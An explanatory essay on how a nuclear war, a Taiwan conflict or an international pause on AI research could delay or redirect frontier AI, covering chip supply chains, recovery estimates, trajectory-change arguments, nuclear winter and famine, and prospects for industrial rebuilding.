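# Nuclear war and an international pause on AI research: how each could change the long-run course of AI

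## How can an interruption change where AI ends up?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2020s, mostly because a small number of companies, chiefly in the United States and China, keep building larger and better systems. Two kinds of event could interrupt that work for years. A nuclear war would destroy many of the factories, power grids and trade links that the work depends on, and kill many of the people who do it. An international agreement could ban the work for a time or limit its pace. A war would be a catastrophe whatever it did to AI, while an agreement would be a deliberate policy, but both raise the question of whether the interruption would only delay the same AI or lead to something different.

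Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date and the work of building their successors. People worry about interrupting this work, or failing to interrupt it, because it may lead to transformative AI or superintelligence. Transformative AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, would far outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

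### What frontier AI is made from

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress. Training a frontier system takes vast amounts of data and compute, which covers the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much capability developers get from both. All three depend on skilled people and money. An interruption affects some of these inputs more easily than others, depending largely on how few places and firms hold them.

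Compute is controlled by the fewest organizations. Scher notes that only a handful of companies make cutting-edge chips, among them TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, and many of the leading factories are in Taiwan. Cost explains much of this concentration. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the chip industry whose figures mostly date from around 2012, puts the price of a chip factory at about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, unadjusted for inflation. At the time, twenty manufacturers could produce an old generation of chips, but only five could produce the newest. The essay argues that the industry would stay concentrated even if someone tried to spread it out, because smaller factories would make more expensive chips without the savings from enormous volume.

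Algorithms are much harder to restrict. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips provide. That is more than a household owns, but within reach of a university department. Some ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, though, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs a lot of compute too. Data is somewhere in between, because anyone can copy text from the public internet, but companies also train on licensed and specially made material that they do not share. Money limits who can work at the frontier mainly because compute is expensive, so only very large firms and states rich enough to match them can do it.

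Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI progress. The count would range from thousands, if it included only technical staff at the frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it included every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company.

That head count may soon matter less, since the frontier companies are working to automate their own engineering and research. Scher writes that people are still important to the work in 2026, but he expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. He thinks that by the time any international agreement took force, AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it. Such systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially when a model is small enough to run on a home computer. If his forecast is right, an interruption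 in 2029 would come when the field was in a very different state than in 2026.

### Pause, slowdown and halt

A pause is an agreed, temporary stop to building more capable frontier AI. A slowdown lets the work continue at a limited pace, and a halt has no planned end. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want something closer to a halt, a global ban of unlimited duration. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

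The case for stopping AI research depends on how long the stop lasts. Bostrom, a philosopher, begins by comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, counting only the interests of people already alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 with it, because medicine could then keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives the longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be a third. Once Bostrom allows for safety research lowering the risk during a delay, he finds that a delay, usually of less than ten years, is better whenever the starting risk is substantial and research makes reasonable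 progress. His argument against a permanent stop therefore doesn't rule out a pause, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A nuclear war fits none of these descriptions. Nobody would agree on its terms or plan its end, and it would damage hospitals as well as chip factories.

### What an interruption can change

The simplest effect of an interruption is that advanced AI arrives later, which would most affect people alive at the time. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that advanced AI might one day reduce, or roughly 620 million over ten years. Nobody knows how many of these deaths AI would prevent, or how soon after its arrival.

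An interruption can also change who builds the AI. A war might devastate the leading country, and a state that stayed out of it might make the next attempt. During a pause, those behind could catch up, or a party that cheats could pull ahead. Such a shift could be deliberate, since the AI Futures Project wants more companies and countries to share the power that AI brings.

An interruption can also change the conditions under which people build AI, including safety knowledge (understanding of how to make a powerful system do what its makers intend), institutions such as laws and inspectorates, and trust between rival states. A peaceful ten-year pause could improve all three, but a decade of famine and rearmament after a nuclear war could leave the same technology to frightened governments with nobody to check them.

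An interruption might also change which kind of AI comes first. *Slowing Moore's Law* considers a case where copying a human brain into software takes enormous computing power, while AI designed from scratch might need less if its methods are clever enough. Slowing only chip progress would then make AI designed from scratch more likely to come first, and slowing only progress on methods would favor brain copies. Slowing both together might change only the timing. The same reasoning applies to any interruption that sets back hardware more than ideas, as a war probably would.

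### Why would a few years matter over centuries?

There is a serious argument that a temporary interruption would delay AI but make no difference in the long run. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which says that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, people eventually gain even the capabilities a neglected technology would provide, either because they find another route to them or because tools and understanding improve until developing the technology takes very little effort.

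Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might do science forever without developing some technology they could have developed. The conjecture also assumes that research continues, and a collapse or a permanent ban could end it for good. The past offers little guidance on whether that would happen. *Slowing Moore's Law* observes that chips improved for more than sixty years without a major war in the countries that made them and without anyone seriously trying to slow the improvement, so their steady improvement is weak evidence about how progress would fare during such a war or a serious attempt to slow it.

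Suppose that the conjecture is true all the same. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows how little a pure delay would then do. He draws humanity's future as a curve v(t), the value of human civilisation at each moment, running from today (t = 0) to its end (t = τ). The total value of the future is the area under the curve. A delay of d years slides the curve to the right and inserts d extra years at today's level, v(0). If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the Sun, the delay also cuts off the last d years, and the loss comes to about

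(v(τ) − v(0)) × d.

If the delay also postpones humanity's end by the same amount, for example because humanity destroys itself with a technology that also arrives later, no final years are lost and the delay adds about v(0) × d. Neither formula contains the length of the future. Unless a longer future also reaches a higher level of value, a ten-year delay loses or adds about the same amount of value whether humanity lasts for a million years or a billion. Ord's approximation assumes that value changes slowly around the present, and transformative AI could make that assumption false. No real war would be a pure delay either, because it would also kill people and destroy what they had built.

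Even a small change in the chance that humanity has a long future can matter far more than a delay. If the future would last a million years at a steady level of value, losing ten of those years removes one part in 100,000 of its value. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point removes one part in 100 of its expected value, a thousand times as much. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*. He argues that each year's delay in reaching very advanced technology loses an extremely large number of possible lives, but that someone who wants the most good overall should still put safety ahead of speed.

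### Speeding up and changing course

Extinction is only the extreme case of a wider distinction that Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, draws. He pictures the world's trajectory as a set of graphs over time, showing wealth, technology, happiness and so on. Some actions move the world along those graphs faster. A trajectory change alters their shape. Had Thomas Edison not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mostly sped things up. The US Constitution was different. A particular set of men wrote it, they could easily have written another, and it is hard to amend, so their choices still shape what the government does. The essay *Past and future trajectory changes* sets three tests: the effect must last extremely long, it must not be something that would have happened a bit later anyway, and it must matter morally.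 (The essay keeps the term for changes other than preventing an existential catastrophe; Beckstead includes those.)

Like the light bulb, AI is being pursued by several companies using similar methods, so if one dropped out, another would probably develop it. Who controls the first very powerful systems, what goals those systems have, and what rival states have promised each other seem to depend more on the circumstances in which AI arrives, much as a constitution depends on the circumstances in which it is written. The usual objection is that such arrangements don't have lasting effects, since empires fall and political settlements seldom last several centuries.

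Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) replies that powerful AI could remove the causes of that churn. Rulers have always died, failed to pass on their values intact and left institutions that drifted. A dominant government with sufficiently advanced AI could train a system to understand and enforce a constitution, make police and military robots obey it, and store copies in many places. It could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept to their goals. Permanence could also come in stages, since a group secure in power for ten years could use that time to become secure for twenty, and then for forty. The essay also predicts that AI will at some point improve so fast that a small lead could become decisive, so who builds it could matter a great deal.

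This argument depends on technology that nobody has built. Developers would have to learn to give an AI a stable goal, and someone powerful would have to want to use one this way. Forethought claims only that events with such lasting effects are fairly likely within present lifetimes. But even a moderate chance means that an interruption could matter even if AI comes anyway, because it may have changed the arrangements that then stay in place.

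Suppose frontier development stops from 2027 to 2037, delaying superintelligence from 2035 to 2045. In one version, the same companies return to the same plans, nobody has learned anything about safety, and the same governments distrust each other as before. The company that would have won in 2035 wins in 2045 and runs its system under the same rules. Many people have died who might have lived, but by 2200 a historian could not tell from the state of the world that development had ever stopped.

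In another version, researchers spend the ten years learning to check what goals a system has, while the United States and China get used to inspecting each other's data centres. The system of 2045 then answers to two governments instead of one company, and the charter they give it may still be in force in 2200. The lasting change could as easily be for the worse. If a military programme had continued in secret for those ten years, its commanders would write the charter.

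## How long would a war set back AI development?

The length of the delay would depend mainly on how badly the war disrupted chip production. Data centres outside the war zone would keep running, and people could still copy trained systems and published methods. But frontier developers need a constant supply of new chips, most of which come from Taiwan. A war there could delay AI by several years even if no bomb fell on the United States. A small nuclear war far from the chip factories might hardly delay it, while one between great powers could set it back by well over a decade, even if parts of industrial society survived.

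### What AI needs and where it comes from

Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Very few firms can do the hardest parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Japanese firms supply much of the silicon and the light-sensitive coatings. The fast memory that sits beside an AI processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the processors. It also does about 90% of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's chokepoints.

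Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors range from 62% to more than 90%. The often-repeated figure of 92% dates from 2019. The 62% estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which used 2024 data on factory capacity and counted all cutting-edge processors, including those for phones and personal computers. For AI, the higher estimates are closer to the truth. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the advanced processors in AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), though a small part of its production now takes place in Arizona.

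The other things AI needs are easier to find outside Taiwan. A disproportionate share of AI data centres are in the United States and draw power from its grids. The money comes mostly from the profits of a few large American technology companies and from the bond market, and total spending may soon pass $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Skilled staff are harder to replace, especially in the chip factories, because much of what TSMC's engineers know comes from experience and is not written down.

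### A war or blockade over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics modelled both a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a full war in which the United States intervenes. The war scenario assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither China nor the United States strikes the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. Its analysts think it plausible that the fighting would last a few months, but they count a full year for simplicity.

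A war over Taiwan could stop its chip factories even if China didn't target them. Missiles meant for military targets could hit them by accident, cyberattacks could cut off their power, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. A blockade would also stop the tankers that bring in gas, which generates 30–40% of Taiwan's electricity. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists many possibilities, including that the Taiwanese government or TSMC's own staff might wreck the machines to keep China from using them.

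Losing Taiwan's factories would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge processors by 62% and of less advanced ones by 31%. Bloomberg Economics assumes that manufacturers would have to cut production by the same percentage as their chip supply fell, since a phone can't be sold if it lacks one essential chip. Under this assumption, production of advanced electronics falls by 60% in a blockade. In a war it falls by 75% outside China, because export controls and shipping disruption also affect factories elsewhere. In an earlier version of the model, reported in The Columbian's *Xi Biden and the 10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, the wartime fall was 85% because Bloomberg also assumed a severe loss of South Korean chips.

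None of these figures is specific to AI chips. Their supply could fall further than the average, since TSMC makes and packages nearly all of them. Fighting that closed South Korean ports would also cut off most of the memory that AI processors need. There would be little spare supply to make up for the loss. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said a lack of chips, not of power, is holding back new data centres. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* cites a confidential industry report from 2022, which found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

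AI developers would nevertheless keep almost everything they already had. They could keep training and running models on their existing chips. The models' weights, the numbers a system learns in training, would still be on company servers, and anyone could still read the published methods. So AI would probably keep improving, but more slowly, until the chips began to wear out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. But owners retire some chips early because better ones have come out, and in a shortage they would have good reason to keep using the old ones.

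#### Rebuilding outside Taiwan

How long the shortage would last is much less certain. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These may not measure the same thing, since a rival could learn to make equally good chips long before it could make as many.

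Peacetime experience suggests that 20 months is too short for full recovery. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. They also describe the shortage that began in 2020, when carmakers cancelled their chip orders at the start of the pandemic and then could not get them back. As a result, carmakers built about 11 million fewer vehicles in 2021. They needed fairly simple chips and would have paid well for them, and no factory had been bombed, yet the industry could not meet the demand in under three years. In late 2022, some chip-making machines had delivery times of 24 to 30 months. ASML shipped about 55 of its most advanced machines that year, each of which fills 40 freight containers.

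The fifteen-year estimate, on the other hand, depends on the assumption that almost everything would have to start from nothing, which is becoming less true. TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026) reports that the plan covers ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. The first factory already makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. The second should reach volume production in the second half of 2027, and builders started on a third in 2025. The finished complex will hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel also have factories outside Taiwan, although their technology has fallen behind TSMC's.

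The date of the war therefore matters a lot. In 2027, Arizona would have one or two working factories, and their AI chips might still be impossible to finish. When Mickle's article appeared, TSMC was sending the chips it made there for Nvidia to Taiwan for packaging. A war after all ten factories and both packaging plants were finished would leave a much better base to build from. Even then, the American plants would have to run without help from Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its experienced engineers. Mickle also cites an industry forecast that the United States will have only 10% of the world's chip production of all kinds in 2030, about the same as in 2020, because other countries are building factories too.

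A recovery time of roughly three to six years for AI chip production seems more plausible than either extreme, provided that ASML, the Japanese suppliers and the South Korean memory plants survived the war. That range is a judgement based on these building times. A country that gave AI chips priority over phones could get some AI chips much sooner.

A war could also make AI development harder to fund. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output, with South Korea losing 23% and the United States 6.6%. Bloomberg warns that the American loss could be larger because share prices and business investment depend so heavily on optimism about AI. AI companies would at first have less to spend money on, since few chips would be available. Paying for new factories during a depression would be harder, and governments would probably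 have to provide much of the money.

#### Who would lose more?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, since the West would lose its source of new AI chips while China has invested in making its own. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* treats this as less certain. China has also depended on Taiwan for much of its computing power, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The United States would also start with more chips installed. The disagreement is mostly about how fast each country could expand production once the war began. Capturing TSMC's factories would probably not help China much, because it would need their engineers' cooperation and foreign parts.

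### A limited nuclear exchange far from the chip industry

Suppose instead that India and Pakistan attacked each other with a few dozen nuclear weapons. Millions of people could die, and the survivors would face burns, radiation and the loss of their hospitals. Neither country has a factory that makes advanced AI chips. India would lose software engineers, chip designers and data centres, but the main centres of AI research would survive, as would copies of the weights and methods and nearly all of the world's AI chips.

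A conventional war might affect AI development far from the fighting by disrupting supplies of fuel and materials. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, cutting off about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip factories use for cooling. In a tentative analysis that April, Epoch AI concluded that even a long closure would probably not derail the growth of AI computing.

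This was because chipmakers can pay almost any price for energy and helium. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices in Asia would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories, whereas gas prices had risen by about 70%. Chipmakers could also outbid other buyers for helium. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia were more exposed, since higher energy costs could make some of them unprofitable. Iran also attacked data centres in the Gulf. Gulf states that lost oil income would have less to invest in AI, but they were investing only tens of billions of dollars a year.

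Similar reasoning would apply after a nuclear exchange in South Asia, as long as ships could still reach East Asia. Nobody would need to rebuild chip production, so any delay would come from slower growth. The first wartime use of nuclear weapons since 1945 could frighten investors much more than the Iran war did, and the big technology companies might cancel data centres that they could still build. The worst case for AI would be smoke from the burning cities cooling the climate enough to ruin harvests around the world. A government facing famine might not let chipmakers outbid other buyers for fuel the way they can for helium.

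### A nuclear war between great powers

A nuclear war in which the United States and either China or Russia attacked each other's homelands could remove everything that limits the damage in the Taiwan scenario. Many of the world's AI data centres are in the United States, and so are the factories that would replace Taiwan's. The Netherlands is in NATO, and Japan and South Korea host American forces, so a single war could reach ASML, the Japanese suppliers, the South Korean memory makers and TSMC.

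The length of the setback would depend heavily on which countries fought. A war between the United States and Russia might leave East Asia's chip factories intact but destroy many of their customers and possibly ASML, which supplies their lithography machines. TSMC could then keep making chips for a time with the machines it had, and where AI development continued would depend on who bought them. A war between the United States and China would be far more likely to destroy the Asian factories too.

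If the whole chip supply chain broke, the estimates for rebuilding after a Taiwan war would no longer apply, because they assume that someone can still order lithography machines. A country without ASML would have to learn to make the lenses and lasers that go inside these machines, and then the machines themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that people can do much of the work of expanding chip production at the same time, but not when they need one tool to build the next. Surviving countries could return to older kinds of chips much sooner, since more firms know how to make them, but they would need far more chips and electricity for the same amount of computing.

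Knowledge would survive better than factories. Papers on AI methods and the weights of many publicly released models are stored on computers in almost every country. The weights of the most capable models are usually secret and kept in far fewer places, so a war could destroy every copy. It would also kill many of the people who know how to use these models, since AI researchers tend to live in a few large urban areas. Chips in undamaged countries would still work, but only where there was reliable power.

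Nuclear war could damage power grids even far from the cities it hit. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics and drive harmful currents through long power lines. When the United States detonated a weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, some streetlights failed in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away.

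Experts disagree about what such a pulse would do to a modern grid. In 2008 a US congressional commission warned of very widespread blackouts that could last for months or longer. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, expected only regional blackouts and few destroyed transformers. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so if the commission is right, American data centres could be idle for a long time even if all their chips survived. The pulse would matter much less than the direct attacks if the institute is right.

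### A toy estimate of the delay

A simple formula shows which of these uncertainties matter most. It estimates how long the world would take to get back to the amount of AI computing power it had before the war:

Years to regain pre-war compute = r + ln(1/s) / ln(g)

Here r is the number of years without new chips, s is the share of the old chips still working when production restarts, and g is the factor by which the total stock grows each year after that. After t years of growth, the world has s × gᵗ times its pre-war compute, so it returns to the pre-war level when t = ln(1/s) / ln(g).

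With r = 4, s = 0.3 and g = 1.5, the second part comes to about 3 years, for a total of about 7. An s of 0.3 after four years means that about 26% of the chips stop working each year, from war damage or wear. These inputs are invented, and the table shows results for other values. Only the 20 months (1.7 years) and the 15 years come from published estimates for Taiwan. The formula treats both as periods with no new chips, a more severe disruption than either estimate describes.

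| Illustrative case | r | s | g | Years to regain pre-war compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap, with data centres undamaged | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | about 2 |
| Main example | 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | about 7 |
| Main example with slower regrowth | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | about 11 |
| Very long gap | 15 | 0.01 | 1.5 | about 26 |

A long gap both delays the restart and leaves more time for old chips to fail. Even if the stock tripled every year after the restart, recovery in the main example would still take about 5 years. For a distant nuclear exchange that left chip production alone, r would be 0 and s would be 1, so the formula gives no delay, but it leaves out the slower growth that a recession might bring.

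The result would equal the delay to transformative AI only if computing power grew as fast after the recovery as it had before the war, and if methods stayed the same in the meantime. The delay could be shorter if researchers kept finding better methods on their old chips, and it would be longer if computing power grew more slowly in a poorer world.

### A forecast from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of such interruptions in a contest entry on the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They defined this as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed on a large scale. Assuming that the world was otherwise on course for transformative AGI, they gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042. Multiplying the two gives a 30%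 chance that war causes such a delay.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" attributes most of the war risk to Taiwan. It puts the chance of a nuclear war between great powers that delays transformative AGI past 2043 at only 7%. It considers AI more likely to escape derailment by a pandemic (90%) or a severe economic depression (95%) than by war. Combined with the paper's overall estimate for war, these figures leave about a 60% chance of avoiding all three. Multiplying in seven other conditions, including cheap robots and much cheaper computing, brings the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 to 0.4%.

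Their estimate that a new chip factory takes three to five years still looks about right, since TSMC committed to its second Arizona plant in 2022 and expects volume production there in 2027. But they greatly underestimated demand. They put Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about $16 billion a year and called its growth of 50% a year "blistering". At that rate, it would have reached about $60 billion a year by mid-2026. Instead, Nvidia made $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). The world therefore has far more AI chips than they expected by now, and a war that stopped production today would leave more computing power in place.

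Timing matters even more for their forecast of war. They expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period, and they advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of derailment risk. If their 40% risk of severe war is spread evenly over the 19 years from 2023, the risk in any five-year period is about 13%. A war would also have to cause a very long delay to count as derailment. If transformative AGI were due in 2031, the seven-year delay in the main example would move it to 2038, which would not count. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk of a shorter delay, which could still change who builds AGI.

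### Could a war speed AI up?

Governments at war spend heavily on any research that might help them win, so a war could also make some kinds of AI arrive sooner. The American research effort in the Second World War is the best-known precedent. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which President Roosevelt created in 1941, paid universities and companies to work on radar, mass-produced penicillin and fuses that set off a shell near its target. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about three years after the army took charge. The army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of shells.

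But the United States did this work in laboratories and factories that were safe from bombing. It also had workers and machinery left idle by the Depression, and it could make or import most of the materials it needed. A country that had just lost access to Taiwan could hire more engineers and still have no advanced chips for them to use. The wartime programmes also focused on results that would arrive before the fighting ended. Today that would favour using existing AI in drones, intelligence work and cyberattacks over a long effort to build far more capable AI.

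*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes how a war could either speed up or delay advanced AI. If leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive during a war, they might start secret projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with little room for safety research. They would also have reason to attack each other's data centres and chip factories, and enough sabotage could delay advanced AI significantly. Which effect was stronger would depend on whether a government could protect its own computing power better than its enemy could destroy it.

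A government could also speed up its own AI project by taking chips from everyone else, even as the world as a whole fell behind. Suppose the largest AI company in a country held a tenth of the country's AI chips before the war, and only 30% of the country's chips survived. A government that seized all the surviving chips would have three times as much computing power as the company had before the war. It could use them to train a more capable system or to run thousands of copies of an existing one for its armed forces. The choice would probably depend on how soon it expected the war to end.

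## Would AI development resume after industrial collapse?

AI development would probably resume eventually, even after the worst nuclear war researchers have modelled. Humanity would very likely survive, and the survivors would have books and machines to learn from. But advanced chips come from a large, closely connected world economy, and rebuilding one could take from a few decades to many centuries. The recovery would depend heavily on how many people starved, since famine could kill far more than the explosions.

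### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city ignites materials kilometres away with its flash of heat, and its blast breaks up buildings, which can start more fires in the rubble. With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose rising column of hot air carries soot high into the atmosphere. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above most weather, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which makes them rise further.

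A thick enough layer of soot would spread around the world and block sunlight. Land would cool quickly, rainfall would change within about two weeks, and crops would fail. Scientists call this a nuclear winter. Oceans respond slowly, so the temperature changes could last for decades after the smoke cleared, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

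The best-known famine estimates come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They studied six wars that would put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. For each war, they used climate simulations to estimate changes in sunlight, temperature and rain, and models of major crops and wild-caught fish to estimate the loss of food. They found that more than 5 million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost every country, and that livestock and fish could not make up for the lost crops. More than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. According to Common Dreams (2022), the world's average calorie production would fall by 90% about four years after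 the American-Russian war.

These death estimates assume that countries stop trading food. *Ice age conditions after even "limited" nuclear war would starve billions* (2022) bases them on the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion. The worst case would therefore kill at least three-quarters of humanity and leave at most 1.7 billion people alive, roughly the world population in 1900.

### How much soot would rise?

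Scientists disagree most about the start of this process. Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues have long argued that burning cities would send millions of tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues tested this with detailed simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They modelled a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and followed the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke. The resulting temperature changes were small, brief and mostly near the Arctic.

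An earlier team from Rutgers, Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research had found that a similar war would cause a global nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the difference to the two groups' assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulations had too little fuel and too much wind, ended too soon, and left out the heat released as clouds form, which could lift smoke higher. For their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos scientists ran new simulations with a range of fuel loads. They also pointed out that their winds, at 2.4 metres per second, were gentle enough for a firestorm, but accepted that they had more work to do on the clouds.

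*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a later study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated individual smoke plumes from the same war and fed their soot into a global climate model. It did not estimate how likely firestorms were, which is much of what the other groups dispute.

Even if Reisner and colleagues are right about India and Pakistan, their result may not apply to a war between the United States and Russia. Many American and Russian warheads yield far more than 15 kilotons, and each would set fire to a much larger area. Predictions about the worst wars have therefore had the least independent checking.

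Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee did not take a side. It did no modelling, did not predict the outcome of any particular war and, as instructed, left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is especially large for the fires, their emissions and how people would respond. It also thought some older studies had assumed implausibly large wars, with tens of thousands of powerful warheads. Its own largest scenario has 2,000, and it considered countries more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. Until they do, the figure of 5 billion deaths is better treated as a serious possibility than as a forecast.

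### Would enough people survive?

Human extinction would end AI development for good, but nuclear war alone seems unlikely to cause it. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from global catastrophes, thinks extinction within a generation would be very unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, wrecked infrastructure and severely cooled the climate. Of the 800 million people left, she expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions could live on leftover supplies, fishing and farming adapted to the cold. They would have to do so for at most a decade before normal farming became possible again.

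Her main reason is that survivors would live in many scattered groups, and all of them would have to fail. Suppose that only 8 million people survived, in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If each group's fate were independent of the others, the chance of losing all of them would be

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000.

Groups facing the same nuclear winter would not be fully independent, so the real risk would be higher. But conditions would vary widely between regions. Rodriguez notes that farming could become impossible in the northern hemisphere while people in parts of the southern hemisphere could still grow food.

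Researchers connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit, think that good preparation could save many of the people who would otherwise starve. They study foods that need little sunlight or can grow in the cold, such as seaweed, hardy crops moved closer to the equator, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out diets from these foods for a winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot. Xia and colleagues were more pessimistic about adaptation, but the example of adaptation in their summary is cutting food waste, which is much less ambitious than building new food industries.

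The ALLFED approach depends on how much industry survives. A factory that turns wood into sugar needs steel, power and engineers, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* treats the state of industry and trade after the war as a major uncertainty. ALLFED researchers have also looked at ways to keep society running without a power grid, such as running vehicles on gas made from wood, as many people did in Europe during the Second World War. Keeping farms and lorries going would also help later recovery, because people with enough to eat can spend time repairing machines.

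Even a country that nobody attacked might have to manage without foreign trade. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates which crops could feed New Zealand's population through nuclear winters of different severity if all foreign trade stopped, including trade with Australia. A country that could feed itself might still run short of fuel, medicines and spare parts.

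### The case for rebuilding

The philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery in his book *What We Owe the Future*. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised his chapter on collapse, considers a war that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would be far better placed to rebuild because they could use or take apart surviving machines, and some would probably be engineers, chemists or farmers. The channel concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries.

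Survivors would also have libraries. The world has about 2.6 million, including roughly 900,000 in countries without nuclear weapons, so even a very large war would leave many copies of basic textbooks. People would also know that electricity, vaccines and computers are possible, which the first inventors had to discover. Inventors who know that something works, and perhaps have a broken example to study, can skip many dead ends.

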